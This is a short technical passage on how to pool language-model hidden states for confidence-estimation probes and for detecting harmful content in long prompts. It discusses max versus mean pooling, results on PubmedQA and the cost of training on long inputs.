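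A pooling rule can help with longer inputs because a designer can predict how extra length affects an average or a maximum. Planning for a change of subject is harder because nobody knows in advance how the new hidden states will relate to correctness.

It is unclear which pooling rule would suit confidence estimation. An invented date in a long biography is like a harmful passage in a long prompt, so taking the maximum over windows might find it. But a math solution can contain a mistake that the model later corrects, and the maximum would still count that mistake against the final answer. Averaging over the answer's tokens was the most robust rule in Stacey and colleagues' combined results, but that advantage came from answers of about two words. On PubmedQA, where answers are about 37 words long, no pooling rule did much better than chance once the training data changed.

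Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, largely because the hidden states did not fit in the processors' memory. Most answers are far shorter than a million tokens, so including long answers in a confidence probe's training data may be simpler.
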